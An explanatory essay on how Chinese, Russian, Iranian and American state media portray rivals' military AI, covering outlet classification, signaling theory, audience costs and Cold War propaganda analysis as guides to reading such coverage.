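# How state media portray rivals' military AI, and what those portrayals signal

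## State media, military AI and three ways to read a story about a rival

State media are news organisations that a government owns, funds or directs. China, Russia, Iran and the United States all have them, and all four also have news outlets close to the armed forces. These outlets regularly run stories about how rival countries use artificial intelligence in war. Some present the rival's AI as reckless, others as a threat, and others as less capable than its makers think. Each story contributes to a strategic narrative, an account of itself, a rival or the world that a government promotes to influence how others act. Foreign analysts study these stories for evidence of what a government thinks or fears. How much they can learn from a story depends first on who published it.

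### Who counts as state-aligned

The State Media Monitor is a database of state and public media that the Media and Journalism Research Center has published since 2021. Its *State Media Matrix* sets out three tests for classifying outlets. An outlet meets the funding test if direct state support makes up at least half of its annual budget. It meets the governance test if the government owns most of it or picks most of its board on political grounds. The third test, editorial control, is whether journalists can decide for themselves what to cover and how.

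The Monitor considers editorial control the hardest of these to assess. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *State Media Monitor Methodology* ranks laws and official statements that give an outlet a propaganda role as the top tier of evidence, followed by press, academic and NGO reports, and then by interviews and content analysis. The label therefore depends mostly on how an outlet is run and only a little on what it prints, so a researcher can use the label to study the outlet's coverage of American drones without circular reasoning.

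An outlet that meets all three tests is "state-controlled". A "captured public" outlet is one that the state owns or manages and whose coverage it steers, without proof that the state provides most of its funding. A "captured private" outlet has private owners but follows the government's line. Four further categories cover independent outlets. In the November 2026 edition of State Media Monitor's *Global Study*, governments or interests tied to them control or have captured 493 of 588 entries.

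The term "state-aligned outlet" is a little wider than any of these categories. It covers any news organisation or official channel whose editorial line a government controls or strongly shapes, regardless of who funds it.

### The Chinese, Russian and Iranian outlets

Xinhua is China's national news agency and has the rank of a ministry. State Media Monitor's *Xinhua* cites rules dating from 1950 under which Xinhua's text of a central government announcement prevails if versions differ. A Xinhua feature on the Pentagon's software does not have that authority. The agency also writes reference reports for officials, so its public wire is only part of what it tells the Chinese state.

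*People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and outsiders read its commentaries as the Party's own voice. State Media Monitor's *People’s Daily* (2025) explains that groups of writers sign under standing pseudonyms, which help readers judge how much authority a text has. *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid from the same group, has more latitude, so a harsh line about the United States there is weaker evidence of the leadership's view than the same line in *People's Daily*.

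*PLA Daily* is the flagship newspaper of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Hope (2026), in *State Media Signaled Purges Prior to Zhang Youxia's Demise*, reviewed its coverage from before the investigation of Zhang Youxia, a top general, and concluded that observers might have seen his fall coming. This is some reason to read the newspaper closely, though Hope was reading in hindsight and studying a domestic purge, not a foreign threat. China Global Television Network (CGTN) addresses viewers abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's State Media* lists it among the outlets in which Beijing has invested heavily, partly to make them seem more professional.

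Russia's state news agency, TASS, is a state enterprise that traces its origins to 1904. State Media Monitor cites an unexplained dismissal there as evidence that the government can remove senior managers directly. The television network RT serves mainly foreign audiences. State Media Monitor's *RT* reports that the network spent 31.7 billion roubles in 2024, including 28.6 billion from the state budget. Sputnik belongs to a different organisation, Rossiya Segodnya. According to State Media Monitor's *Rossiya Segodnya*, that organisation's founding decree lets the president appoint and dismiss its head and requires it to cover Russian state policy for people abroad. Margarita Simonyan is editor-in-chief of both RT and Rossiya Segodnya, so matching stories on RT and Sputnik are poor corroboration of each other.

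In Iran, Press TV is the English-language channel of the state broadcaster, IRIB, whose head the Supreme Leader appoints under the constitution, according to State Media Monitor's *Islamic Republic of Iran Broadcasting (IRIB)*. The news agencies Fars and Tasnim are closer to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the regular army, and the BBC's *Iran media guide* lists both as its affiliates. State Media Monitor's *Fars News Agency* (2025) classifies Fars as state-controlled throughout, whereas the Monitor added Tasnim to its list in the latest cycle as captured private media. Its *Other Iranian State Captured Media* (2026) still cites the US Treasury and Iranian and international media analysts as evidence of Tasnim's tie to the Guards.

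### The American case

The US Agency for Global Media (USAGM) is the federal agency for civilian broadcasting abroad. It runs Voice of America (VOA) and the Office of Cuba Broadcasting, and it funds separate non-profit companies, including Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia. Federal law requires officials to respect the professional independence of all these broadcasters, but people have long doubted that independence. Victoria University of Wellington's *Trump silences the Voice of America* (2025) mentions that the agency's outlets had to carry government-mandated editorials and that critics faulted VOA for dwelling on adversaries such as Russia and Iran. The article still holds that editorial safeguards set these outlets apart from state-controlled media.

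The Monitor classed USAGM as independent from 2022 to 2024 and as state-controlled from 2025. *Independence Under Siege* (Dragomir and Jasin, 2025) called this the year's most dramatic shift anywhere, and described funding freezes and a purge of managers after President Trump's administration took direct control. Losing funding does not by itself make a broadcaster a mouthpiece, and State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025, since updated) bases the 2026 label on reports of interference in coverage. In January 2026 the American radio network NPR reported that the executive overseeing VOA's Persian service had urged editors not to book guests who might criticise Trump. Four VOA journalists have since sued, alleging that managers suppressed coverage and made VOA run White House talking points almost verbatim. The government has asked the court to dismiss the suit.

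The label applies only to the federal broadcasters. The non-profit companies, such as Radio Free Asia, need separate assessments, so VOA's label does not cover a Radio Free Asia report on Chinese drones.

The agency's leadership is still unsettled. In March 2026 a federal judge ruled that Kari Lake had served unlawfully as its acting chief executive, and struck down the measures that had cut the agency to its legal minimum. An appeals court then suspended the judge's order that staff return to work. In November, appeals judges held that officials could not remove VOA's director, Michael Abramowitz, without the approval of a bipartisan board, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Trump administration illegally fired Voice of America director, federal appeals court rules* (2026). Trump had earlier dismissed that board's members. On 1 December, the Senate Foreign Relations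 Committee voted 12–9 to advance Sarah Rogers, the president's nominee for chief executive, according to the committee's *Readout* (2026). VOA broadcast in 49 languages before March 2025. In October 2026 State Media Monitor counted eight, and English was not among them.

The Pentagon's press office and regional commands issue statements and videos, which are official speech and don't claim to be journalism. The Pentagon also owns the newspaper *Stars and Stripes* and pays half its costs, although Poynter's *Government-Funded Media* describes the paper as editorially independent. A federal personnel office has added questions to the paper's job applications about how applicants would advance the president's policies. The paper's leaders said that nobody had consulted them, that applicants don't have to answer the questions, and that the paper still aims to be objective.

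Here is how the Monitor graded the main outlets in 2026.

| Outlet | Who stands behind it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Xinhua | China's State Council | Captured public |
| *People's Daily*, *Global Times* | Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party | Captured public |
| TASS | Russian state | State-controlled |
| RT | Non-profit body that a Russian state agency founded | State-controlled |
| Sputnik | Rossiya Segodnya, a Russian state enterprise | State-controlled |
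| Press TV | IRIB, Iran's state broadcaster | State-controlled |
| Fars | Outlet close to the Revolutionary Guards | State-controlled |
| Tasnim | Outlet close to the Revolutionary Guards | Captured private |
| Voice of America | US Agency for Global Media | State-controlled |

These labels make VOA look more state-run than Xinhua, which is absurd as a guide to whose stories carry a government's views. The funding test causes this. Xinhua's published accounts show a direct appropriation of 29.3% of its 2026 budget. The Monitor could not prove that the state supplied half of the agency's funding, so it moved Xinhua out of the top category that year, while stressing that Party control was as tight as before.

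The labels help in choosing which outlets to study, but they are a poor way to rank them. A rough ranking by authority is more useful for judging a story about a rival. Official statements come first: remarks by ministry spokesmen, Pentagon releases, and announcements that Xinhua carries as the government's text. Commentary in *People's Daily* and *PLA Daily* comes next. *Global Times*, RT, Sputnik, Press TV and the two Iranian agencies come third. They reliably show what their governments will tolerate or want to spread, but are less reliable guides to policy. VOA comes last because its staff and the courts are still contesting political direction.

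Labels also change the results of research that depends on them. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) assembled WorldStateMedia, a dataset of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages, drawn from web pages that developers use to train language models. They applied the Monitor's 2025 labels to every article back to 2013. The United States supplies the most English pages, 15.7 million, compared with 8.26 million from Russia and 2.35 million from China. Of the American pages, 58.3% count as coming from controlled outlets, a share that would be zero with the 2024 labels.

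Other findings in the dataset are more robust. The share of English state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, and it still rose from 33% to 82% under the Monitor's 2022 labels. The last jump came when independent publishers blocked web crawlers, so part of the rise has little to do with propaganda. Li and colleagues also found that the distinctive vocabulary of Russian state media differs between English and Russian, so it is risky to treat RT as a sample of what Russians read. They did not study military AI, and their data end in mid-2025.

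State outlets account for a small part of American talk about Chinese AI. Most of it comes from officials, members of Congress, companies and the private press, and Li and colleagues note that private outlets dominate mainstream American media. Comparing *People's Daily* with VOA therefore means comparing a central outlet in the Chinese system with a marginal one in the American system.

### What armed forces use AI for

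Military AI is AI that armed forces use, and most of it sorts information. Software picks out vehicles in satellite pictures, translates intercepted conversations, predicts when an engine will need repair, drafts plans and searches computer networks for weak points. Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without further human action, are a smaller group but attract far more debate. The Chinese military uses the term "intelligentized warfare" for war in which AI is central to command and combat.

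The best-known American example is Maven. The Pentagon began the project in 2017, when it had more drone video than its analysts could watch, and the early software marked objects such as vehicles and buildings in the footage. The current Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, and its algorithms flag objects that may be military targets. After an operator checks a flagged object, the software can suggest which aircraft or battery might strike it, and a commander approves or refuses. Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that sorts data and recommends targets or actions to a human commander. Critics doubt how much judgement the commander exercises when recommendations arrive quickly and in large numbers, and their doubts give foreign outlets ample material.

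Two events in 2026 put such systems in the news around the world. On 28 February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. State Media Monitor refers to the reported killing of the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, in late February. During the previous war, in June 2025, an Israeli air strike had hit the headquarters of Iran's state broadcaster, IRIB, and killed staff during a live broadcast. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that it was using AI tools to sift data in the 2026 campaign and that humans made the final decisions about what to strike. The statement confirms that the tools were used but does not show how much they contributed to any particular strike.

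The other event was a quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, a day before the war began, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon moved to designate it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court. Because the events were so close together, a foreign editor could present them as one story, in which the American military punished a company for setting limits and then went to war using AI.

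### Three readings

Analysts can read a state media story about a rival's military AI in three ways. On the threat-perception reading, the story shows what the government behind it fears. On the mobilization reading, officials promote the story to win support, money or unity at home. On the escalation reading, the story leads the rival to arm, threaten or strike, whether or not anyone intended it to.

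The three readings concern a belief, a purpose and an effect, so one text can fit more than one of them. For example, the Chinese defence ministry warned that American military AI could bring about a world like that of the film *The Terminator*. Chinese officers may really worry about American targeting software. The warning could also help the PLA argue for its own AI programmes, and American officials could quote it as proof of Chinese hostility when asking Congress for more money. The wording doesn't settle which of these is happening, because a warning is easy to issue and so isn't a costly signal, meaning one that a bluffing sender would be unwilling to send. Evidence of fear has to come from private records, evidence of mobilization from audiences and budgets at home, and evidence of escalation from the rival's later conduct.

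## When words about a rival carry information: signaling theory

A warning about a rival's weapons is easy to issue. Signaling theory, which economists and political scientists developed during the Cold War, explains when official words can still carry information. Most of the theory concerns threats and promises a government makes about its own future conduct. A story about a rival's AI describes the rival's conduct, so the theory needs some adapting.

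### Why anyone believes a public threat

The economist Thomas Schelling started with bargaining over a price. A buyer gains by claiming that a low offer is their highest, so the seller discounts what the buyer says. Schelling saw the same credibility problem in "massive retaliation", the American policy, announced in 1954, of answering even minor aggression against an ally with general nuclear war. Reiter (2025) explains in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that carrying out this threat would have been suicidal, so an enemy might conclude that Washington would abandon the ally instead.

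Schelling's remedy was for a government to give up some of its freedom to back out. Schelling wrote that a credible threat should leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" in carrying it out. Public statements can limit that freedom, and they carry information when the speaker would lose something by going back on them. For example, a president who openly promises to defend an ally stakes the country's reputation on the promise, since breaking it would make other allies doubt theirs.

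Robert Jervis, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a statement or act whose meaning rests on a shared understanding, such as a diplomatic note. Liars can send signals as easily as honest people can, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he boasted of missiles the Soviet Union did not have. An index is something observers believe is tied to the sender's real abilities or intentions, such as a missile's range in a test or a remark the speaker thinks is private. Indices are harder to fake, but a government that learns which ones its rivals watch can try to stage them. An analyst who searches a Xinhua feature for hidden fear is treating it as an index, although its editors wrote it for an audience.

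Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if it costs the sender the same whether it is true or false. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can carry information when sender and receiver want partly the same thing, and that it becomes vaguer as their interests diverge. Military rivals share few interests, and Trager (2024), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, notes that in highly adversarial settings, threats without direct costs sometimes cannot change the other side's perceptions. But Beijing and Washington both want to avoid an accidental nuclear war, so a Chinese warning about AI in nuclear command may deserve more attention than a general complaint about American recklessness.

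*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) presents a formal model of a public confrontation between two leaders, each of whom can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, the domestic political penalty for making a public threat and then retreating, and this cost grows as the confrontation goes on. Staying in therefore gives the other side some evidence that the leader is willing to fight. In the model, observable military strength has no direct effect on which side backs down once the crisis has begun, but the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to do so.

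A calculation much cruder than Fearon's model shows the mechanism. Suppose a leader who does not intend to fight threatens a rival. The leader gains *v* if the rival gives way and loses *a*, the audience cost, if the rival stands firm and the leader has to retreat. If the rival gives way with probability *p*, the leader gains on average by bluffing when *p* × *v* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *a*. With even odds and a prize worth 10, this holds as long as the audience cost is below 10. If the audience cost is zero, it always holds, so every leader makes threats and nobody learns anything from them.

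*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes tying hands from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they create a cost that they will incur only if they fail to follow through; the standard example is an audience cost. They sink costs when they incur them at the outset, for instance by mobilising troops. In the notation above, a sunk cost deters a bluffer if it exceeds *p* × *v*. Fearon concluded that leaders generally do better by tying their hands, although this locks them in and raises the risk of war.

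Reiter disputes that governments behave this way. Governments fear being dragged into the wrong war, so they keep ways to stay out and prefer to sink costs. Reiter says every alliance treaty since 1945 has wording that lets signatories stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. Reiter also finds that states have not given computers the power to start wars, even with the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which is often described as a doomsday machine. This is a reason to doubt claims that a rival has let a machine decide to go to war, but it is less relevant to software that picks targets during a war.

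Audience costs are also very hard to measure. If they were large enough to see, leaders would foresee them and never back down, so researchers would have nothing to record. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) mentions that some scholars call them the "dark matter" of political science for this reason.

### Audience costs in autocracies

Fearon expected democracies to signal more credibly than autocracies. Smith (1998), in *International Crises and Domestic Politics*, modelled why voters might punish a leader who breaks a public commitment. In the model, voters treat the outcome of a crisis as evidence of the leader's ability. Statements that deter enemies also improve the leader's standing at home, so a leader has reason to make them in any case. They are therefore credible only if the leader suffers for not honouring them.

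Voters cannot easily remove three of the four governments whose outlets are discussed here. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argued that a politburo or a junta can take the voters' place as the audience if three conditions hold. People around the leader must be able to act together to punish a retreat, they must think backing down from a threat is worse than never making one, and foreigners must be able to see that the leader is at risk.

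Officials who want to remove a leader find it hard to act together. One who moves alone may go to prison, while one who moves with enough others may gain influence under the successor. Their chances therefore depend heavily on who controls the secret police and senior appointments. The officials who removed Khrushchev in 1964 waited until they had the KGB's cooperation, and nearly all of the top officials kept their posts afterwards. Saddam Hussein's subordinates had no such chance. Using data on militarised disputes between states, Weeks found that democracies had no significant signaling advantage over most autocracies. The exceptions included personalist regimes, in which one ruler controls the police and the appointments, and regimes too new or unstable for outsiders to judge.

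Applying this scheme to the present takes some guesswork. By Weeks's account, China should be able to generate audience costs because it is a single-party state. But Weeks also treats purges and repeated dismissals as visible signs that a leader faces no real check, and China has recently purged several generals, including Zhang Youxia. Russia under Vladimir Putin looks closer to the personalist type. The classification Weeks used does not cover Iran after its revolution. Weeks saw no reason to expect a special disadvantage in stable regimes of that sort, but since the reported killing of Ali Khamenei, outsiders have had less evidence about who could punish an Iranian leader.

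Weeks's argument does not require a free press, because regime insiders will know about a threat and a retreat without reading about them. State media matter more for the mass public. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, identified one way that public can make a signal costly. Stopping a nationalist protest is risky for an authoritarian government, so its choice to allow or stifle one is informative. A protest it allows could turn into unrest, and that risk makes concessions to the foreign power harder. Public opinion may put some pressure on a government even without a protest, since survey experiments in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* found that Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat. A feature about American targeting software involves neither a protest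 nor a threat, and its editors can drop the subject the next day.

### What describing someone else's weapon costs

A Chinese spokesman might say that China will shoot down any American autonomous drone that enters a certain zone, or that American autonomous drones are reckless. If a drone enters the zone, everyone can see whether China fires, and a leader who does nothing may suffer for it. No similar event would test the charge of recklessness. If it is exaggerated, few people at home can check, and those who can have little reason to punish a government for thinking too badly of a rival.

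The American government knows more about its own drones than any Chinese newspaper does, so it can learn little about them from Chinese coverage. But it can learn something about what Beijing believes or wants others to believe.

Describing a rival's weapon can still be expensive in some circumstances:

- The description comes with a commitment. "This system is dangerous, and if it deploys near our border we will deploy ours" is a threat, and audience costs can attach to it.
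- The details expose a source. A government that publishes a rival's secret test results may lose the agent or the intercept that supplied them, which is a sunk cost.
- The story concedes weakness. A military newspaper that calls a rival's system superior embarrasses its own service. That makes the admission more informative than abuse, though less so if the service is asking for money.
- The criticism sets a standard for the speaker. An armed force that condemns AI targeting and then adopts it invites a charge of hypocrisy, but this costs something only if an audience it cares about presses the charge.
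- The public comes to expect a response. After months of stories about a reckless enemy, a leadership may find an agreement with that enemy harder to sell at home.

Most of these costs rise with the authority of the speaker. A defence ministry spokesman can commit the government in a way that a *Global Times* columnist cannot. Routine hostile coverage, by far the most common kind, incurs none of these costs and so remains close to cheap talk.

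### Costly signals about AI

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the theory to AI. It uses the four mechanisms in Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021), which added installment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's tying hands and sinking costs. A government ties its hands by publicly committing to test its AI models, for example, or by voting for a rule in an international body. It sinks costs by building large testing facilities. Installment costs fall due later, as when a state accepts continuing verification of its AI systems or an accounting of the chips in its data centres. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can recover them over time depending on how it behaves. CSET's example is investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret.

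CSET defines a costly signal as one for which the sender loses something if it backs down or breaks its word. That fits tying hands well but sunk costs poorly, because the sender has already incurred those whatever happens next. More important for state media, all of these examples concern the sender's own AI. A government that wanted to show real concern about military AI could give something up by accepting limits on its own systems, whereas condemning a rival's systems leaves its own programme untouched.

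Even costly signals may work badly here. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked how the United States could persuade adversaries that it would not use very powerful future AI to threaten their survival. They found audience costs weak, since American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country gained by it. They also described a "power shift" problem, in which a cost that looks large today seems trivial to a state that AI has made far stronger, and a "type shift" problem, in which a government's aims change after it has sent the signal. They were writing about a hypothetical future advantage, not the targeting software now in service, but a promise about that software could also outlast the officials who made it.

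CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies may weigh costs differently from governments. Patell and Guest quote research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Those researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to the power of the American state, although DeepMind had not set out to send China a military signal. Chinese coverage of an American company's product may therefore reflect a sincere belief about the US government, even if the belief is wrong.

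Sending several signals at once, which CSET calls multivalent signaling, can strengthen a message or muddle it. The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026 muddled the American message. A Chinese officer could take the company's refusal to drop its limits as evidence that American military AI has limits, or Trump's order against the company as evidence that it soon won't have any. An editor in Beijing could pick either interpretation, so the choice would be better evidence of the editor's purpose than of American policy.

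### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. John Herz named the problem in 1950. In a 1978 article, *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether a state can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and the two kinds of weapon look alike, because even a state that wants only to protect itself must then buy arms that frighten its neighbours.

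AI makes a rival's intentions harder to judge. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that foundation models, large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks, lower the cost of turning civilian technology to military use. Foreign observers then struggle to judge why a state is building them. Autonomous weapons raise the same problem. An analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center forecast that Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field large numbers of cheap autonomous systems, would fuel the security dilemma between the United States and China. The American systems would prompt more autonomous weapons and defences in response, according to the analysis, perhaps to Beijing's advantage because China has a stronger commercial drone industry and lower production costs.

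In these accounts the weapons frighten people, and it is less clear what stories about them add. The reasoning about cheap talk counts against the idea that these stories cause escalation. If a rival knows that hostile stories appear in both calm and tense times, it has no good reason to change its plans because of one more. A story can cause escalation only if something else also happens. The rival's officials may misjudge how authoritative the story is, or its legislators may quote the story to win money for a programme they already wanted. A story may also accompany a deployment that would have alarmed the rival anyway, in which case the story is wrongly blamed for the deployment's effect.

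Credible signaling could ease the security dilemma, and Fearon suggested that it might do so between democracies. In the rivalries covered here, however, the United States faces three autocracies. If Weeks is right, autocracies can still make credible threats, at least when their leaders answer to other officials. But a state in a security dilemma needs to reassure its rival, and a story that calls the rival reckless does not do that.

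### How far a story should move an estimate

The drawbacks of sending a signal matter because they make some evidence more likely in one situation than in another. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing is alarmed by a particular American targeting system. Suppose too that hostile coverage appears 90% of the time when the government is alarmed and 80% when it isn't, because editors run such stories anyway. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

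If hostile coverage appears in 90 of 100 cases with alarm and in 80 of 100 cases without it, then 90 of the 170 cases with coverage involve alarm, or about 53%. The analyst started at 50%, so seeing the coverage barely changes the estimate.

Now suppose the analyst finds an internal study ordering countermeasures against that system, and that such a study exists 60% of the time when the government is alarmed and 10% of the time otherwise. The government is alarmed in 60 of the 70 cases with a study, or about 86%. Even under alarm, such a study is less common than hostile coverage, but it is more informative because it is so much rarer when the government is calm. If the two are independent, adding the hostile coverage raises the estimate only to about 87%.

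In general, an analyst multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods. That ratio is 90 to 80, or 1.125, for the coverage and 6 for the study. The starting point still matters. An analyst who began at 20% would reach about 22% after the coverage alone, or 60% after the study alone.

On these figures, the absence of hostile coverage is more informative than its presence. Such coverage is absent in 10 of the cases with alarm and 20 of the cases without, so its absence would lower the estimated probability of alarm from 50% to about 33%. A sudden stop in an outlet's attacks on a rival's weapon is therefore worth examining.

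A large number of stories can mislead because stories from state-aligned outlets are often not independent. Ten independent stories, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would together raise an estimate of 50% to about 76%. If ten editors followed one instruction, their stories provide about as much evidence as one, and the estimate rises only to about 53%.

An analyst can therefore learn more from changes in an outlet's hostile coverage than from the number of hostile articles. It helps to know how often the outlet runs such stories when nothing in particular is happening, and then to look for departures from that baseline, such as a new target, an unusually senior author, or more technical detail than general propaganda needs.

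### What each reading predicts

The same reasoning applies to other features of a story. The table lists what one would expect to find under each reading. These expectations are deduced from the theory and have not been tested.

| Feature | Threat-perception reading | Mobilization reading | Escalation reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of publication | Home language, including specialist journals that few foreigners read | Home language, in outlets with a mass audience | The rival's language, or a text that people there translate and quote |
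| Timing | Soon after the rival tests, fields or uses a system, and still going once the news has moved on | Around budgets, elections, recruitment drives and anniversaries | Before the rival's own announcements and deployments |
| Rank of speaker | Officers and engineers who would have to face the weapon | Political leaders and popular commentators | Anyone whom the rival takes to speak for the government |
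| Match with private writing | Close, with the same systems and the same worries | Loose, with private writing calmer or more interested in copying the weapon | The rival's internal papers cite the story |
| Later spending | Countermeasures against that particular weapon | More money for the armed forces or for AI in general | The rival spends more and gives the story as a reason |

Checking whether state media's claims match officers' private writing is the best way to distinguish fear from mobilization, since officers usually have less reason to exaggerate to one another than to the public, although they have some when competing for funds. The language of publication is weaker evidence, because machine translation now lets American readers read a Chinese article within minutes. Comparing an outlet's home and foreign editions helps more, since a warning that appears only in English was probably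 not meant to rally Chinese readers.

A government's later spending is ambiguous evidence that it felt threatened, because it may buy AI weapons out of fear or because its generals lobbied for them. Only purchases aimed at a specific threat, such as jammers tuned to one kind of drone, favour the first explanation. Timing can be just as hard to interpret. A story from early March 2026 could be a response to the quarrel with Anthropic or to the war with Iran.

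Testing the escalation reading takes different archives and often a different language, because the evidence lies in the rival's capital.

### One campaign, several aims

Chubb and Wang (2023), in *Authoritarian propaganda campaigns on foreign affairs*, give a reason to think that more than one explanation in the table may apply at once. They studied China's intense propaganda campaign over the 2016 South China Sea arbitration, in which an international tribunal rejected much of China's maritime claim. Scholars had offered four explanations for such campaigns: a government may want to mobilize supporters, signal to foreigners, divert attention from trouble at home, or pacify an angry public. Foreign policy analysts had often treated these explanations as competing. Chubb and Wang worked out what evidence to expect under each one, and argued that all four applied to the 2016 campaign.

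If they are right, evidence of mobilization is not necessarily evidence against fear, and the probabilities of the two can add up to more than 100%. Each reading needs to be tested against the possibility that it is false, as in the example above, where the alternative to alarm was no alarm.

The three readings also don't fully cover their four aims. Diversion roughly fits under mobilization, since both concern support at home. Pacification doesn't fit there, because a government that wants to calm its public may play down a danger. A story that calls American AI overrated might have that purpose, and its confident tone would then not be evidence that officials feel confident. Signaling also fits poorly, because a government may hope that its warning will deter the rival, and if the rival does hold back, the story has had an effect abroad without any escalation.

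This argument rests on one campaign, which can show that several aims are compatible but not how often they occur together. A foreign army's software is also likely to anger the Chinese public less than a ruling on territory does, so the government would have less anger to use or calm.

No evidence could refute an account in which every state media story serves some aim. Chubb and Wang avoid this problem by tying each aim to evidence that a researcher could look for and fail to find.

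## What Cold War archives show about propaganda and fear

Outsiders often learn what a government privately feared only after it has fallen. The Allies captured many of Nazi Germany's papers in 1945, and since 1989 historians have worked in the archives of several former Soviet allies, although the KGB's files in Moscow have never been generally open. Researchers can therefore compare what outsiders once concluded from German or Soviet propaganda with what officials were telling each other at the time, but nobody can yet do this for stories about military AI.

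### Scoring inferences from Nazi broadcasts

In 1941 the US government created a service to monitor foreign radio, which became the Foreign Broadcast Intelligence Service (FBIS). Many of its analysts were academics. One of them, Hans Speier, was an émigré who had been studying German war propaganda in New York, according to the CIA's *FBIS Against the Axis*. *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), an internal CIA memo, reports that Harold Graves, the senior administrator, recalled having no idea how to begin until someone suggested sorting and counting. The analysts soon noticed patterns they could use without counts, and gave up an elaborate coding system that the psychologist Jerome Bruner had helped design. Speier had them record how much authority each commentary carried.

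Alexander George, one of the wartime analysts, reconstructed their method in *Propaganda Analysis* (1959). When a government faces a situation such as a retreat, its leaders judge how serious it is, form expectations and settle on a policy. Officials then set a goal for propaganda, choose techniques and put out the words that foreigners hear. The analyst works backwards from those words, asking first what the propagandist wanted listeners to think or do, and then which belief, plan or event would explain wanting that at that moment. Several explanations usually fit, and the analyst chooses among them by looking at how the same propagandists have behaved before.

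In 1944, Graves gave Congress an everyday example. When parents ask their son who won a fight and he answers that the other boy didn't fight fair, they know he lost. Graves suggested that when German radio dwelt on enemy atrocities, the war might similarly be going badly for Germany. According to the memo, the second inference needs support that the first doesn't, such as earlier occasions when German media had used atrocity stories to distract from defeats. Likewise, when an outlet complains today that a rival's targeting software breaks the laws of war, the complaint might mean that the software works well, but this is a guess without a record of how that outlet behaves.

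George compared the analysts' inferences with captured German documents, particularly the diaries of propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels. Of the inferences George could score, 81% were correct.

That is a good record, but it is hard to say how much the analysts owed it to the broadcasts. George had no control group, and someone who knew only that Germany had lost an army at Stalingrad could have guessed that its leaders were worried. He could also check an inference only if a relevant document survived, and Goebbels's diaries probably cover best the subjects Goebbels was putting on the radio. Inferences about matters German leaders kept off the air may have been less accurate and harder to check.

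In one of the book's 20 case studies, British analysts had to decide whether German promises of retaliation for Allied bombing referred to a real weapon. They assumed that German propaganda would not deliberately mislead the German people on such a matter, and concluded that the weapon existed. They also assumed that Goebbels would not risk promising revenge more than three months before it could happen, and used that limit to work out when German leaders expected to use the weapon. The CIA's review of the book, *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, calls the British work brilliant and notes that American analysts did less well with the same propaganda.

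The British reasoning depended on an audience that would notice a broken promise. Germans under bombardment would notice if the promised revenge never came, but few readers of a story about a foreign army's software could ever tell that it was wrong. The method also estimates what leaders expect, which may differ from what happens. Even if an analyst correctly infers when leaders expect a weapon to be ready, a bombing raid on the factory can delay it.

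The American analysts also missed signs that Germany was concerned about North Africa before the Allied landings there in 1942. Their British colleagues had instructions to look for such signs, but the Americans did not and kept searching for German views about a second front across the English Channel or in northern Europe. An analyst who reads Chinese newspapers only for signs of fear of American AI could make the same kind of mistake.

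Predicting an enemy's next move was harder than diagnosing its state of mind. *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (George, 1955) treats prediction as a separate problem and discusses the possibility that a government will skip the usual propaganda preparation to keep a major action secret.

The archives support a version of the threat-perception reading for Nazi Germany, since broadcasts reflected what leaders believed and expected. But they did so because Goebbels was trying to manage opinion at home, so analysts had to work out how a broadcast was meant to mobilize Germans before they could infer the belief behind it. Much of what they inferred concerned Germany's own position, and only some concerned fear of an enemy weapon.

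The result should apply best to media that leaders control closely. The memo dates from 1988, when Soviet editors were gaining freedom under Mikhail Gorbachev, and it warns that the traditional method assumes leaders deliberately use the media as instruments. *PLA Daily* fits that assumption better than *Global Times*, and the private American press does not fit it at all.

FBIS, which later became part of the CIA, went on to apply the method to communist media, where long files of past statements let analysts tell a routine Chinese warning from a rare one. *Propanal* (Terrazas 2021), a US Army thesis, describes an early success. On 1 November 1950, the analysts inferred from an unusual propaganda campaign that at least 100,000 Chinese troops had entered the Korean War. That figure was much closer to the truth than the 18,000 volunteers other agencies were reporting.

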